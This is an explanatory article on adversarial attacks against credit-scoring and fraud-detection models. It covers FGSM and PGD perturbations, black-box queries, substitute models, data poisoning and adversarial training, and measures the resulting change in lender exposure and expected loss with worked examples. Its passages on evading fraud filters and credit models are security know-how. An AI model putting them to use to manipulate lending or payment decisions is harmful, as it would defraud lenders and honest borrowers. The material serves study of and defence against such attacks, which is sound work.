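# Adversarial risk in financial models: how deliberately altered inputs change exposure, and how the change is measured

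## What do financial prediction models decide, and what is exposure?

A financial prediction model is a formula that turns facts about a borrower, a payment or a market into a number, usually a probability or a forecast. Analysts fit it to past records. Lenders then use the number to accept or refuse loans, payment firms use it to stop suspicious transfers, and traders use it to choose what to hold. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes how software often acts on the number automatically, approving credit or blocking a transaction, with few chances for people to intervene. Anyone who can change the number can therefore change where money goes. Research on adversarial risk in finance studies people who do this deliberately by altering the inputs of a model already in use.

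### From an application to an amount at risk

*Robust Classification of Financial Risk* (Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues, 2018) used 421,095 loan applications from 2015 to LendingClub, a US online lender. Its model took 44 continuous inputs and 6 discrete ones. The continuous inputs included the applicant's FICO score (a standard US credit score), debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-income ratio, and the discrete ones included the applicant's state. LendingClub graded each applicant from A, with interest rates of 5 to 8%, to G, with rates of 25 to 29%.

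A grade is a coarse substitute for the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower fails to repay within a set period. Suppose a hypothetical lender predicts PD directly, and someone applies for a $10,000 loan. The lender uses logistic regression, a common form of credit scorecard, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, here 6%. This is below the lender's cut-off of 10%, so it approves the loan and pays out. Its exposure to this borrower, the amount of money it could lose if things go wrong, rises from zero to $10,000.

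A second applicant requests the same amount and gets a PD of 12%, so the lender refuses the loan and its exposure stays at zero. If the applicant alters a few inputs and gets a PD just under 10%, the lender approves the loan. The exposure change is the exposure from the altered inputs minus the exposure from the original ones. Here it is the full $10,000, although the PD fell by little more than two percentage points.

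The 10% cut-off depends on what the lender earns and loses on each loan. If the lender earns $500 on a loan that is repaid and loses $4,500 on a default, lending is profitable on average when PD × 4,500 is less than (1 − PD) × 500, which is true when PD is below 500 / (500 + 4,500), or 10%. Approving someone who later defaults is a false negative, because the model missed a bad case, and refusing someone who would have repaid is a false positive. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the two costs. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) puts the false-negative cost in the numerator, which must be a slip, since it would set the cut-off here at 90% and approve nearly everyone.

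A fraud filter follows the same steps in a fraction of a second. The inputs describe a payment, the output is the probability that it is fraudulent, and the filter blocks any payment whose probability is above the cut-off. If it lets a fraudulent $400 payment through, the exposure is $400.

Trading differs a little because the model's output need not be a yes or a no. A forecast that a share will rise becomes a position, say $1 million of that share, and a stronger forecast may lead to a bigger position, so exposure can increase gradually. The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, part of the international standards for bank capital, defines a "risk position" as the portion of an instrument's current value that could be lost through market movements. A trader who only buys shares can lose at most the price paid, while the loss from selling borrowed shares has no upper limit.

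### Putting numbers on the loss

Exposure is the size of a possible loss and doesn't include how likely the loss is. Under the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* (internal ratings-based), banks with their supervisor's permission make their own estimates of what exposure leaves out. The table also includes the two measures that institutions use for bad outcomes across a whole portfolio, where L is the portfolio's total loss.

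| Quantity | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure at default (EAD) | amount owed at the moment of default | $10,000 |
| Probability of default (PD) | defaults ÷ borrowers, over a set period | 6 in 100 similar borrowers within a year: 6% |
| Loss given default (LGD) | loss after recoveries ÷ EAD | $4,500 ÷ $10,000 = 45% |
| Credit expected loss (EL) | PD × LGD × EAD | 0.06 × 0.45 × $10,000 = $270 |
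| Value at risk (VaR) at level p | smallest amount v for which P(L ≤ v) ≥ p | 95th smallest of 100 equally likely losses: $1 million |
| Expected shortfall (ES) at level p | average of VaR over all levels from p to 1 | mean of the five losses above that: $4 million |

For a loan, exposure means EAD, before any recovery. In its rules, the Basel Committee uses "EL" for the percentage PD × LGD and "EL amount" for the sum of money.

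Probability of default (PD), loss given default (LGD) and exposure at default (EAD) all depend on conventions. The Basel Committee considers a borrower in default once a material debt is more than 90 days past due or the bank thinks full repayment unlikely. For consumer loans, a supervisor may extend the 90 days to as many as 180. Banks estimate PD from average one-year default rates over at least five years, which should include good and bad years. LGD must include the cost of collecting the debt and the cost of waiting for the money. EAD must allow for further borrowing. For example, a cardholder who owes $2,000 today on a $5,000 limit may well owe $4,000 by the time of default.

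Expected loss is an average. The lender in the example has an expected loss of $270 but will lose either $4,500 or nothing. VaR and ES instead describe the bad end of the range of losses. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) describes VaR as the minimum loss in the worst cases and ES as the expected loss in those cases. If the five worst losses in the table are $2, $3, $4, $5 and $6 million, and the largest grows to $60 million, VaR stays at $1 million while ES rises from $4 million to $14.8 million.

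Acerbi and Tasche (2002) warn in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that different versions of ES can give different results when losses come in jumps, as they do in a loan book when borrowers default. In the example, averaging all losses at or beyond VaR includes the $1 million loss and gives $3.5 million instead of $4 million. The confidence level also varies, with Baviskar using 95% and the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requiring 97.5% for banks' trading risk, calibrated to a period of market stress.

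According to Baviskar, most earlier studies of attacks on financial models measured only how well the model predicts. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random bad case as riskier than a random good one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two defaulters have predicted PDs of 12% and 5%, and two good borrowers have 8% and 3%, the defaulter has the higher PD in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't account for the money at stake or the lender's cut-off. Halving every PD would leave it unchanged, but a lender with a fixed 10% cut-off would then approve many more people.

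### Adversarial examples and the two gradient attacks

A perturbation is a deliberate change to one or more of a model's inputs, made to alter its output, and the limit on its size is the budget. An adversarial example is an input altered by a small perturbation that makes the model wrong. The idea comes from image recognition, where "small" means that a person sees no difference. That test doesn't suit a loan record, so in finance "small" has to be defined another way, such as by the plausibility or cost of the change. In both fields, the correct answer must stay the same when the input changes. Really paying off a debt is therefore not an attack, because it changes an input but also makes the borrower safer.

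Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the list of inputs, y the true outcome, θ the model's weights, and L now the penalty for a wrong prediction. The gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the penalty rises as each input rises. FGSM keeps only the plus or minus sign of each entry and, in a single step, moves every input by the same amount ε in the direction that makes the prediction worse.

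For logistic regression, this step is exactly the most damaging one available if no input may move by more than ε, and the second applicant shows why. The model adds up its weighted inputs to get the logarithm of the odds, and on that scale a PD of 12% is a total of −1.99. Suppose there are 44 inputs, as in the LendingClub data, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and let ε be 0.05, a twentieth of a standard deviation. Each change shifts the total by only 0.005, but all 44 together shift it by 0.22, to −2.21. That is a PD of 9.9%, so the lender approves the loan. If 12% was the right figure, the lender should expect to lose $100 on it. Few applicants could adjust all 44 inputs, and real limits on what they control make the attack harder. Even so, Goodfellow and colleagues' general point holds that many tiny changes add up when they all push the same way. In their experiment, the step raised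 the error rate of a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

FGSM pushes each prediction away from the true outcome. It lowers the PD of a borrower who will default, which is what a dishonest applicant wants, but raises the PD of a borrower who will repay, which no applicant wants. An experiment that runs the attack on an entire test set, as Baviskar's does, mixes the two effects.

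Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + s · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where s is a small step size and Π pulls the result back to the nearest point within the budget. Baviskar takes ten steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.05. Unchecked, an input could drift by 0.10, and the pull-back stops it at half that. Recomputing the gradient helps when the model is curved, since the best direction may change along the way. On logistic regression it never does, so PGD started from the original record arrives at the FGSM answer after five steps and stays there. Baviskar's small neural network seems to have been nearly as straight over so short a distance: AUROC fell from 0.735 to 0.6584 under FGSM and to 0.6575 under PGD.

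PGD may not find the most damaging input. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final penalties clustered tightly, with no outliers. They take this as evidence that gradient-based methods won't do much better, but they concede that isolated worse points may exist. The damage from a PGD run is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. That bound isn't guaranteed to be close to the worst case for credit records, which have categories, hard limits and ratios that must agree with one another.

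### Errors, recessions and poisoned data

Random errors change a model's output much less than chosen perturbations of the same size. If each of the second applicant's 44 inputs has a random error of plus or minus 0.05, most of the shifts cancel, and the total typically moves by 0.03 (about a third of a percentage point of PD) instead of 0.22. A model can therefore be robust to typing mistakes but still vulnerable to someone who chooses the direction of each change.

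A change in the market is a different problem. In a recession, the records may be accurate, but borrowers with the same income and debts default more often. The Basel requirements on bad years and stress periods address this by using past events that affected borrowers and prices. Nobody chose those events with a particular model in mind.

In poisoning, an attacker deliberately corrupts the data before the model learns from it, and the damage then reaches customers who have altered nothing. Zeng and colleagues report an experiment by Kure and colleagues in which flipping 5% of the training labels cut the share of fraudulent insurance claims that a model caught from 88% to 47%. A perturbation at the time of use (an "evasion attack" in the security literature) leaves the model unchanged and affects the decision on the altered record.

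### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD need the model's gradients, so in their plain form they are white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its taxonomy of attacks NIST (2025), calls this a very strong assumption, made mainly to test a system against the worst adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker only observes outputs. The attacker can estimate gradients by submitting many slightly different records, and recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That number is an obstacle when each query is a loan application, but probably less of one for someone testing a payment filter with small purchases.

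The other black-box method is to train a substitute model, attack it, and hope the attack also works on the target model. Building the substitute may not be the hard part. Sarkar and colleagues had no access to LendingClub's system, so they trained a neural network on the company's data, and it matched LendingClub's grade on 94.46% of test applications.

### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is to train the model on attacked records. At each step, the developer runs FGSM or PGD against the current model, labels the altered records with the correct outcomes, and fits the model to them, alone or mixed with originals. Mądry and colleagues describe this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the most damaging perturbation within the budget, and the outer problem is to find weights that keep the average error under those perturbations (the adversarial risk) low.

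Adversarial training can work well. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a digit-recognition network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely changed the error, which was 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions. When the adversarially trained network still made mistakes, its confidence in them averaged 81.4%. Results were worse on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of small colour photographs, where Mądry and colleagues' network got only 46% right under their strongest attacks. NIST also lists lower accuracy as a common drawback of the method.

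Results on credit data are modest so far. AUROC under PGD rose only from 0.658 to 0.666, regaining about a tenth of the drop from 0.735, although Baviskar writes of recovering a substantial part of the loss. The gap between predicted and observed default rates shrank considerably, from 0.081 to about 0.03, which may be more useful to a lender with a fixed cut-off.

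## How does adversarial risk differ from expected loss?

In machine learning, a loss is a penalty for a wrong prediction, and "expected loss" is the average penalty. In banking, a loss is money that a borrower fails to pay back. Research on attacks against credit models uses both meanings, sometimes in one paper. Baviskar, for example, searches for altered inputs that raise the penalty, then reports how they change expected loss in money. An attack can raise the penalty without costing the lender anything, or cost the lender a lot even as the model's error rate falls.

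### A penalty and a sum of money

The average penalty, or statistical risk, is

E[ loss(f(x), y) ]

where f(x) is the model's output for record x, y is the true outcome, and E is the average over the records the model normally meets. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call this expected risk. Developers estimate it by averaging the penalty over test records that they kept out of training.

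The developer also chooses the penalty. With zero-one loss, the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so the statistical risk is the error rate. With cross-entropy, the usual choice for training, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. A borrower with a predicted PD of 4% adds 0.04 to the total if they repay and 3.22 if they default. The penalty doesn't depend on the size of the loan, so it is the same for a $500 loan and a $500,000 loan.

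Expected credit loss is PD × LGD × EAD, as before. According to the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), banks treat this figure as a cost of doing business and cover it through the interest they charge and through provisions, which are funds set aside for bad loans. Capital is meant to cover losses above the expected level, and the capital formula uses the same PD. A bank whose PDs are too low will therefore charge too little interest, set aside too little for bad loans and hold too little capital.

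Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications for $10,000 loans and loses 60% of a loan, or $6,000, when a borrower defaults. Its model accurately estimates the probability of default at 4% for 800 applicants and 25% for the other 200. The cut-off is 10%, the break-even point if the lender earns about $667 on each repaid loan, so the lender approves the 800 and declines the 200. Its exposure is 800 × $10,000 = $8.0 million, and its credit expected loss is 800 × 0.04 × $6,000 = $192,000.

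The error rate of the same decisions is 18.2%. On average, 32 of the 800 approved borrowers default, and 150 of the 200 declined applicants would have repaid. Most of these errors come from sound business decisions, because a loan to a declined applicant loses the lender an average of $1,000 after interest. The error rate is therefore a poor guide to financial results even without an attack.

### The worst case for every record

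Adversarial risk replaces each record with the most damaging version of it that the budget allows:

E[ max over x′ within the budget of loss(f(x′), y) ]

Mądry and colleagues based their 2017 work on this expression, and they trace formulations of this type to the statistician Abraham Wald. Uesato and colleagues arrive at it through a concern about rare disasters. A model with a low average penalty can still fail badly on a particular input, so for high-stakes uses it would be good to know the largest penalty on any input. Finding that would require searching every possible input and knowing the right answer for each. Searching only near real records is feasible, and if the neighbourhood is small enough, the right answer for the original record should also be right for the inputs around it.

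In the lending example, suppose the model is a logistic regression and the budget is just large enough to turn a PD of 25% into 8%. The same shift in the other direction turns 4% into 14%. The attacker in the formula knows how every loan will end, so they cause the model to approve the 50 declined applicants who would default and decline the 768 approved applicants who would repay. The other 182 decisions were already wrong, so all 1,000 are now wrong and the adversarial risk is 100%.

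This is unlikely to happen in practice. As with FGSM, much of the damage comes from changes that no applicant wants, and the attacker has to foresee defaults that the lender can't. The standard set-up assumes this foresight. In *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021), the adversary picks each perturbation after seeing the model, the record and its correct label. The same paper calls the gap between adversarial and statistical risk "boundary risk". In this example the gap is 81.8 percentage points. It can't be negative, because the budget always allows the adversary to leave a record unchanged.

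Published figures for adversarial risk are usually too low, because they come from particular attacks such as PGD, which give only a lower bound. Uesato and colleagues showed how large the error can be by running stronger searches, including ones that need no gradients, against five published defences for image models. Two defences that had kept 75% accuracy in the original style of test fell, one to below 10% and the other to zero. Only adversarial training held up, at 47%. A low measured adversarial risk may therefore reflect either a robust model or a weak attack.

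### The right answer after a change

Pydi and Jog (2022) write in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that there is no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk. Some of the differences they examine are technical, such as whether the attacker follows a fixed rule, randomises, or shifts the whole distribution of records. They give conditions under which these definitions produce the same number.

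A disagreement about what counts as a successful attack matters more to a lender. Take an applicant who would have defaulted and whom the model declines. The applicant really does pay off a credit card, would now repay the loan, and gets approved. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in use by what they compare the model's new answer with:

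| Definition | The model's answer on the altered record differs from | Does the paid-off card count as an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | its answer on the original record | Yes |
| Corrupted instance | the right answer for the original record | Yes |
| Error region | the right answer for the altered record | No |

All three definitions agree if the model was right at the start and the change is too small to affect the right answer. The second condition often fails for loans. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because under it a successful attack always means the model has made a mistake. However, they assume that a record determines the right answer, and a loan application doesn't determine whether the borrower will default. An applicant who invents a higher salary improves the record without changing the chance of default. A lender therefore has to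 base the right answer on the actual borrower rather than the record.

The formula with the maximum belongs to the corrupted-instance family because y stays fixed while x changes. Pydi and Jog point out that, under this definition, even the best possible classifier has some adversarial risk unless the two classes lie at least twice the budget apart. Borrowers who repay and borrowers who default often have nearly identical records, so no credit model will reach zero adversarial risk.

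*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) defines adversarial risk more narrowly. It excludes both perturbations that change a reference classifier's answer and records that the model already got wrong, which it treats as ordinary errors. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, drop the requirement that the true class stay the same, arguing that any change an attacker can make and afford is a threat if it works. This seems right for exposure, because the lender pays out the money whether or not the true class changes, but it isn't enough for expected loss, which depends on whether the borrower has become safer.

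### When only some people attack

The maximum is inside the average, so the formula puts an attacker behind every record. Suppose instead that a share q of applicants attack and that they are otherwise like everyone else. The average penalty is then

(1 − q) × statistical risk + q × adversarial risk

If 5% of applicants attack, the error rate in the lending example is 0.95 × 18.2% + 0.05 × 100% = 22.3%. This is again an ordinary average, over a mixture of honest and altered records.

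*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues for choosing models by how often an attacker is present. Assuming that an attacker is never present is usually too optimistic, and assuming that one is always present is too pessimistic. If model A is wrong on 5% of ordinary records and 60% of attacked ones, and model B on 8% and 30%, then B is better once the share of attacked records, q, exceeds 3 / (3 + 30), or about 9%. The paper compares an undefended image model with one hardened by a variant of adversarial training. The hardened model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A model trained with PGD was not the best choice at any share, although it was more accurate than the hardened model on ordinary images and more robust than the undefended one.

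Developers often assume that attackers send a certain share of the inputs without stating it. A common form of adversarial training minimises the ordinary penalty plus λ times the worst-case penalty, which amounts to assuming that this share is λ / (1 + λ), or half when λ is 1. A lender that believes 5% of its applications are manipulated would set λ to about 0.05.

The weak point is the assumption that attackers are like everyone else. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, object that an attacker can concentrate on the records that are easiest to push over the line. On a standard set of small photographs, an adversarially trained network got 53% right when the attacks were spread evenly and only 20% when they focused on vulnerable images. So adversarial risk isn't even an upper limit on the error rate among the records that attackers choose to submit.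 A better formula gives each kind of applicant its own probability of attacking, a(x, y):

E[ (1 − a(x, y)) × loss(f(x), y) + a(x, y) × loss(f(x′), y) ]

Here x′ is the input the attacker actually submits, which may not be the worst case. The value of a(x, y) is hard to determine because it depends on how people behave, and testing the model won't reveal that.

### Exposure change

None of these formulas contains an amount of money. Exposure change does. If Aᵢ is the amount that applicant i requests, and d(x) is 1 when the lender approves record x and 0 when it declines, then

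exposure change = Σ Aᵢ × ( d(xᵢ′) − d(xᵢ) )

An applicant who moves from "approve" to "decline" subtracts the full amount, and someone whose PD changes without crossing the cut-off adds nothing.

Research on attacks has no settled definition of adversarial risk. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, attack three kinds of credit model, altering only inputs that applicants control. They report how well the models still rank and classify. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on fraud and credit models, reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how well a model finds rare bad cases without too many false alarms. For an undefended neural network, attacks lowered this score from 0.308 to 0.105 on a set of LendingClub loans and from 0.626 to 0.005 on simulated card payments. Like AUROC, the score ignores the amounts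 at stake. *FraudBench* also sets its attack budget as a distance between standardised inputs, and it calls for future work to use budgets based on money and profit.

*Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) refers to "economically material exposure" but doesn't define it. The paper's main measure, the Risk Amplification Factor, is the fall in AUROC under attack in turbulent markets divided by the fall in calm ones. A factor of 2 would mean that an attack damages the model's ranking twice as much in turbulent markets, but the money lost could rise by more than that, by less, or not at all.

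The formula above gives a net figure, so increases and decreases in exposure offset each other. If an attack gets one applicant approved and another refused for the same amount, the net change is zero, even though the lender now has a different borrower. Totalling the increases and decreases separately would show both changes.

### Fifty altered applications

Suppose 50 of the 200 declined applicants alter their inputs so that the model gives them a PD of 8%, although their actual PD is still 25%. The lender approves them and makes 850 loans instead of 800, which raises its exposure by $500,000 to $8.5 million.

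The lender's figures now include 50 loans at 8%. Each adds 0.08 × $6,000 = $480, so reported expected loss rises by $24,000 (12.5%) to $216,000. The true expected loss on each of these loans is 0.25 × $6,000 = $1,500, so the true total rises by $75,000 (39%) to $267,000.

The gap between the two figures is

true − reported = Σ over approved loans of (actual PD − model's PD) × LGD × amount

which here is 50 × 0.17 × $6,000 = $51,000. The lender can't calculate it at the time, because it doesn't know the actual PDs. Only defaults will reveal them, and slowly. The lender expects 36 defaults and will get 44 or 45 on average. If borrowers default independently, the ordinary spread around 36 is about 6, so a single batch like this could pass for bad luck. Looking only at the loans with a PD of 8% would be much more revealing, since the lender expects 4 defaults there and will get 12 or 13. In a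 real portfolio, honest borrowers would share that band and dilute the signal. If there were 450 of them, with an actual PD of 8%, the default rate in the band would be 9.7%. A bank that later updated its PDs from this record would start to overcharge the honest borrowers.

By the usual measures of prediction quality, the model looks about as good after the attack as before, or slightly better. The error rate falls from 18.2% to 15.7%, because 37 or 38 of the 50 newly approved borrowers will repay, and refusing them had counted as errors. AUROC stays at 0.723 (counting ties as half), because the 50 still rank as riskier than the safe applicants and less risky than the other risky ones, who default at the same rate as the 50. Average cross-entropy rises by less than 3%, from 0.247 to 0.253.

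The way expected loss is computed can mislead too. In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility*, Baviskar multiplies the model's predicted PD by LGD and EAD and averages the result over all records. This is reported expected loss with no approve-or-decline step. For all 1,000 applications here, that average would fall from $492 to $441, and the attack would appear to have saved the lender money, because 50 people look safer and the formula counts them whether or not they have a loan. Readers should therefore check whose PD went into any published loss figure under attack and which loans the figure covers.

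Predicting the exposure change also requires knowing which applicants attack, not just how many. The 50 attackers are 5% of all applicants. If every applicant made the model's PD as low as possible, the lender would approve everyone and its exposure would be $10 million. Weighting that by 5% and the original $8.0 million by 95% gives $8.1 million, but the actual figure is $8.5 million. The weighted figure is too low because all the attackers came from the declined group, where they make up 25%. Approved applicants don't need to attack to get a loan.

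### A lending cap and a better rate

Suppose the lender has funds for only 800 loans and serves applicants in the order they arrive. The 50 attackers take loans that would have gone to 50 applicants with a PD of 4%. Exposure stays at $8.0 million, so the exposure change is zero. Reported expected loss is 750 × $240 + 50 × $480 = $204,000, but true expected loss is 750 × $240 + 50 × $1,500 = $255,000. That is $63,000 more than the 800 × $240 = $192,000 the lender would have expected to lose without the attack.

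This depends on how the lender fills its places. If it ranked applicants by PD, people with an apparent PD of 8% would come after all 800 with a PD of 4%, and the attack would achieve nothing. The attackers would have to get their apparent PD below 4%, and the other applicants might respond by altering their own inputs. Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021) study this kind of competition in *Strategic Ranking*, motivated by college admissions. In their model, an applicant's reward depends on their rank after everyone has made their effort, so the value of an attack depends on what the other applicants do.

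Approved borrowers may also have a reason to alter their inputs, for example if the lender charges safer borrowers less. Suppose 100 of the original 800 make the model give them a PD of 2% instead of 4%. The lender would have approved them anyway, so exposure and true expected loss don't change, but reported expected loss falls by 100 × 0.02 × $6,000 = $12,000. If the lender sets its interest rates to cover reported expected loss, it collects $12,000 less in interest.

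| | No attack | 50 declined applicants get 8% | Same attack, 800-loan cap | 100 approved borrowers get 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 800 | 850 | 800 | 800 |
| Exposure | $8.0m | $8.5m | $8.0m | $8.0m |
| Reported expected loss | $192,000 | $216,000 | $204,000 | $180,000 |
| True expected loss | $192,000 | $267,000 | $255,000 | $192,000 |

The effects of different attacks on reported expected loss can also cancel out. If 200 approved borrowers got their PD down to 2% while the 50 declined applicants got theirs down to 8%, with no cap, the lender would still report an expected loss of $192,000, but its true expected loss would be $267,000.

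### Why the worst prediction need not be the most expensive

If an attacker could reverse every decision in the example, as the adversarial-risk formula allows, maximising errors would also maximise the lender's losses, because it would lend to everyone who defaults and to nobody who repays. Maximising errors and maximising losses become different goals when the attacker can change only some of the records.

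Two attacks can raise the error rate equally but have different financial effects. For example, two attacks might each alter 50 records and raise the error rate from 18.2% to 23.2%. The first makes the lender refuse 50 previously approved applicants who would have repaid, which lowers its exposure by $500,000 and costs it about $33,000 in interest. The second makes the lender approve the 50 future defaulters among the applicants it had declined, which raises its exposure by $500,000 and costs it $300,000.

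Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, give each kind of mistake its own cost. A lender could set a high cost for approving a future defaulter and a low one for refusing a good customer. They tested the idea on images of digits and small photographs, which, they acknowledge, have no obvious costs. Their costs also depend only on the type of mistake, so a mistake on a large loan counts the same as one of the same type on a small loan. In an example from Kireev and colleagues, a fraudulent payment of $2,000 may be worth far more to the attacker than one of $200. If five $200 payments get past a filter, the result is five errors and $1,000 of exposure, while a single $2,000 payment results in one error and $2,000 of exposure.

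Cross-entropy adds another distortion because it can keep rising without changing the lender's decision. Suppose two borrowers will both default. Lowering the first borrower's PD from 8% to 2% raises cross-entropy by 1.39 but adds nothing to the lender's loss, because the loan was already approved. Lowering the second borrower's PD from 12% to 9% raises cross-entropy by 0.29 but gets the loan approved, adding $10,000 of exposure. An attacker who could make only one of these changes and wanted the highest cross-entropy would choose the first, even though it does the lender no additional harm.

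Even the link between cross-entropy and the error rate is weaker under attack. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) uses the same worst-case definition of risk, with a penalty of 1 whenever an attacker can push a record into the opposite class. It notes that no convex penalty, including the cross-entropy used in logistic regression, is "adversarially consistent", so minimizing the worst-case penalty doesn't guarantee the lowest worst-case error rate. The error rate, in turn, doesn't measure how much money is lost.

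The same problem appears when a trader uses forecasts to buy whichever mix of shares has the highest predicted return within a fixed risk limit. If an attacker doubles every forecast, the prediction errors may be enormous, but the best mix doesn't change. But if two shares have forecasts of 5.0% and 5.1%, changing one by 0.2 percentage points could move a large part of the portfolio. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) proves that, for linear problems, multiplying all the predictions by a positive number leaves the loss from the decision unchanged, while multiplying the true values scales that loss in proportion.

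*On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023) tests two versions of the FGSM attack on three problems, including portfolio choice. One version follows the gradient of the prediction error, and the other follows the gradient of regret, which is how much worse the decision turns out than the best one available. When decisions are discrete, a tiny change in a forecast usually leaves the decision unchanged, so the gradient of regret is zero and gives the attack no direction. Farhat therefore uses smoothed approximations of the decision.

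A lender's cut-off has the same flat stretches, which may be one reason researchers attack cross-entropy instead. But if the cut-off is fixed and lending isn't capped, finding the attack that adds the most exposure doesn't require the gradient of exposure. The attacker finds the lowest PD each declined applicant can reach within the budget, then adds up the loan amounts for those whose PD falls below 10%. The calculation doesn't use the true outcome y, so the attacker doesn't need to know who will default, unlike the attacker in the adversarial-risk formula.

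## Do people change model inputs in practice, and what did it cost?

People do alter the inputs that lenders and traders rely on, and the best-measured cases come from the US mortgage boom that ended in 2007. So many of those loans went bad that researchers could compare what the paperwork claimed with what happened afterwards. Borrowers overstated their savings, and the firms that sold the loans to investors misdescribed the loans, neither of which required access to a model's gradients. Most of the evidence is in default or delinquency rates, so estimating the losses in dollars requires some assumptions.

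### Savings just above a round number

Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, looked at the personal assets that US mortgage borrowers reported. Significantly more of them reported an amount just above a round number than just below it. If everyone were honest, the two groups should be about the same size, since there is no obvious reason for $101,000 in assets to be more common than $99,000. The surplus just above round numbers is a sign of misreporting, although it doesn't show which borrowers misreported.

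The borrowers above the line were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their payments, in a sample with an average delinquency rate of 20%. Among applicants with unverified assets, the difference was more than 40 points.

These effects are very large. If they are plain differences between the two groups, and honest borrowers just above a threshold are no riskier than those just below it, then the misreporters must account for the whole gap. Even if every misreporter became delinquent, they would have to make up at least a quarter of the group above the threshold, and at least 40% where assets were unverified. It seems more likely that people who round up their savings also differ in other ways, such as having less money to fall back on. Misreporting was most frequent in areas with low financial literacy or low social capital, which doesn't suggest expert attackers.

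Given this pattern, a lender could treat a report of $100,500 as a warning sign. That would probably work until applicants or their brokers found out and started reporting a different figure, such as $104,000.

Mortgages that required little proof of income, known as "low-doc" loans, attracted risky borrowers as well as false income figures. *Credit Rationing, Income Exaggeration, and Adverse Selection in the Mortgage Market* tries to separate the two effects. Most of the loans' extra risk came from borrowers who could have proved their income but chose not to, and these borrowers were also more likely to exaggerate it. A lender couldn't tell from the higher default rate alone how much was due to false income figures and how much to the kind of borrower who chooses a loan without checks.

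### False descriptions further up the chain

People other than the borrower can also alter a loan record. Banks bought mortgages from lenders, bundled them and sold securities backed by the payments. Investors valued those securities using the loan descriptions that came with them. In *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015) found false information about the borrower's housing equity in 7–14% of loans. These loans defaulted at a rate 70% higher than similar loans. Much of the false information was probably added late in the process, after the borrower had filled in the forms.

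An earlier version of the study, *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (2013), compared the characteristics of each loan disclosed to investors with its actual characteristics at the time of sale. It looked for misreporting of whether the borrower lived in the house and whether a second loan was secured on it. A second loan matters because it reduces the owner's stake. Someone with a $240,000 mortgage on a $300,000 house appears to have a $60,000 stake, but with an undisclosed second loan of $60,000 they have no stake and less reason to keep paying if prices fall.

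A hypothetical $1 billion loan pool gives a rough estimate of the cost to investors. In this pool, accurately described loans default 20% of the time, and each default loses half the amount owed. An investor who believes every description expects the pool to lose $100 million. If 10% of the pool is misdescribed and defaults at 34%, the pool's default rate is 21.4% and its expected loss is $107 million. If the misdescribed share is between 7% and 14%, the expected loss is about 5% to 10% higher than the investor believes. That is modest for the pool as a whole, but investors in the riskiest securities absorb losses first, so most of the extra $7 million could fall on them.

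### Default models that failed without a false entry

A model can also go wrong when every input is accurate. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) that lenders issued between 1997 and 2006 and sold to investors. Investors saw some facts about each borrower, such as the credit score, but not everything the lender could find out. As lenders sold more of their loans, they had less reason to care about facts that investors would not see, and over time they set interest rates using only the reported facts.

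Suppose half of the borrowers with the same reported facts have secure jobs and a 6% chance of default, and half have insecure jobs and an 18% chance. A lender that keeps its loans asks about job security and lends only to the first half, so a model fitted to its records predicts a 6% default rate for anyone with those reported facts. When the lender starts selling its loans, it stops asking and lends to everyone. The true default rate rises to 12%, but the model still predicts 6%. On a $10,000 loan that would lose $6,000 in a default, the reported expected loss is $360 and the true expected loss is $720.

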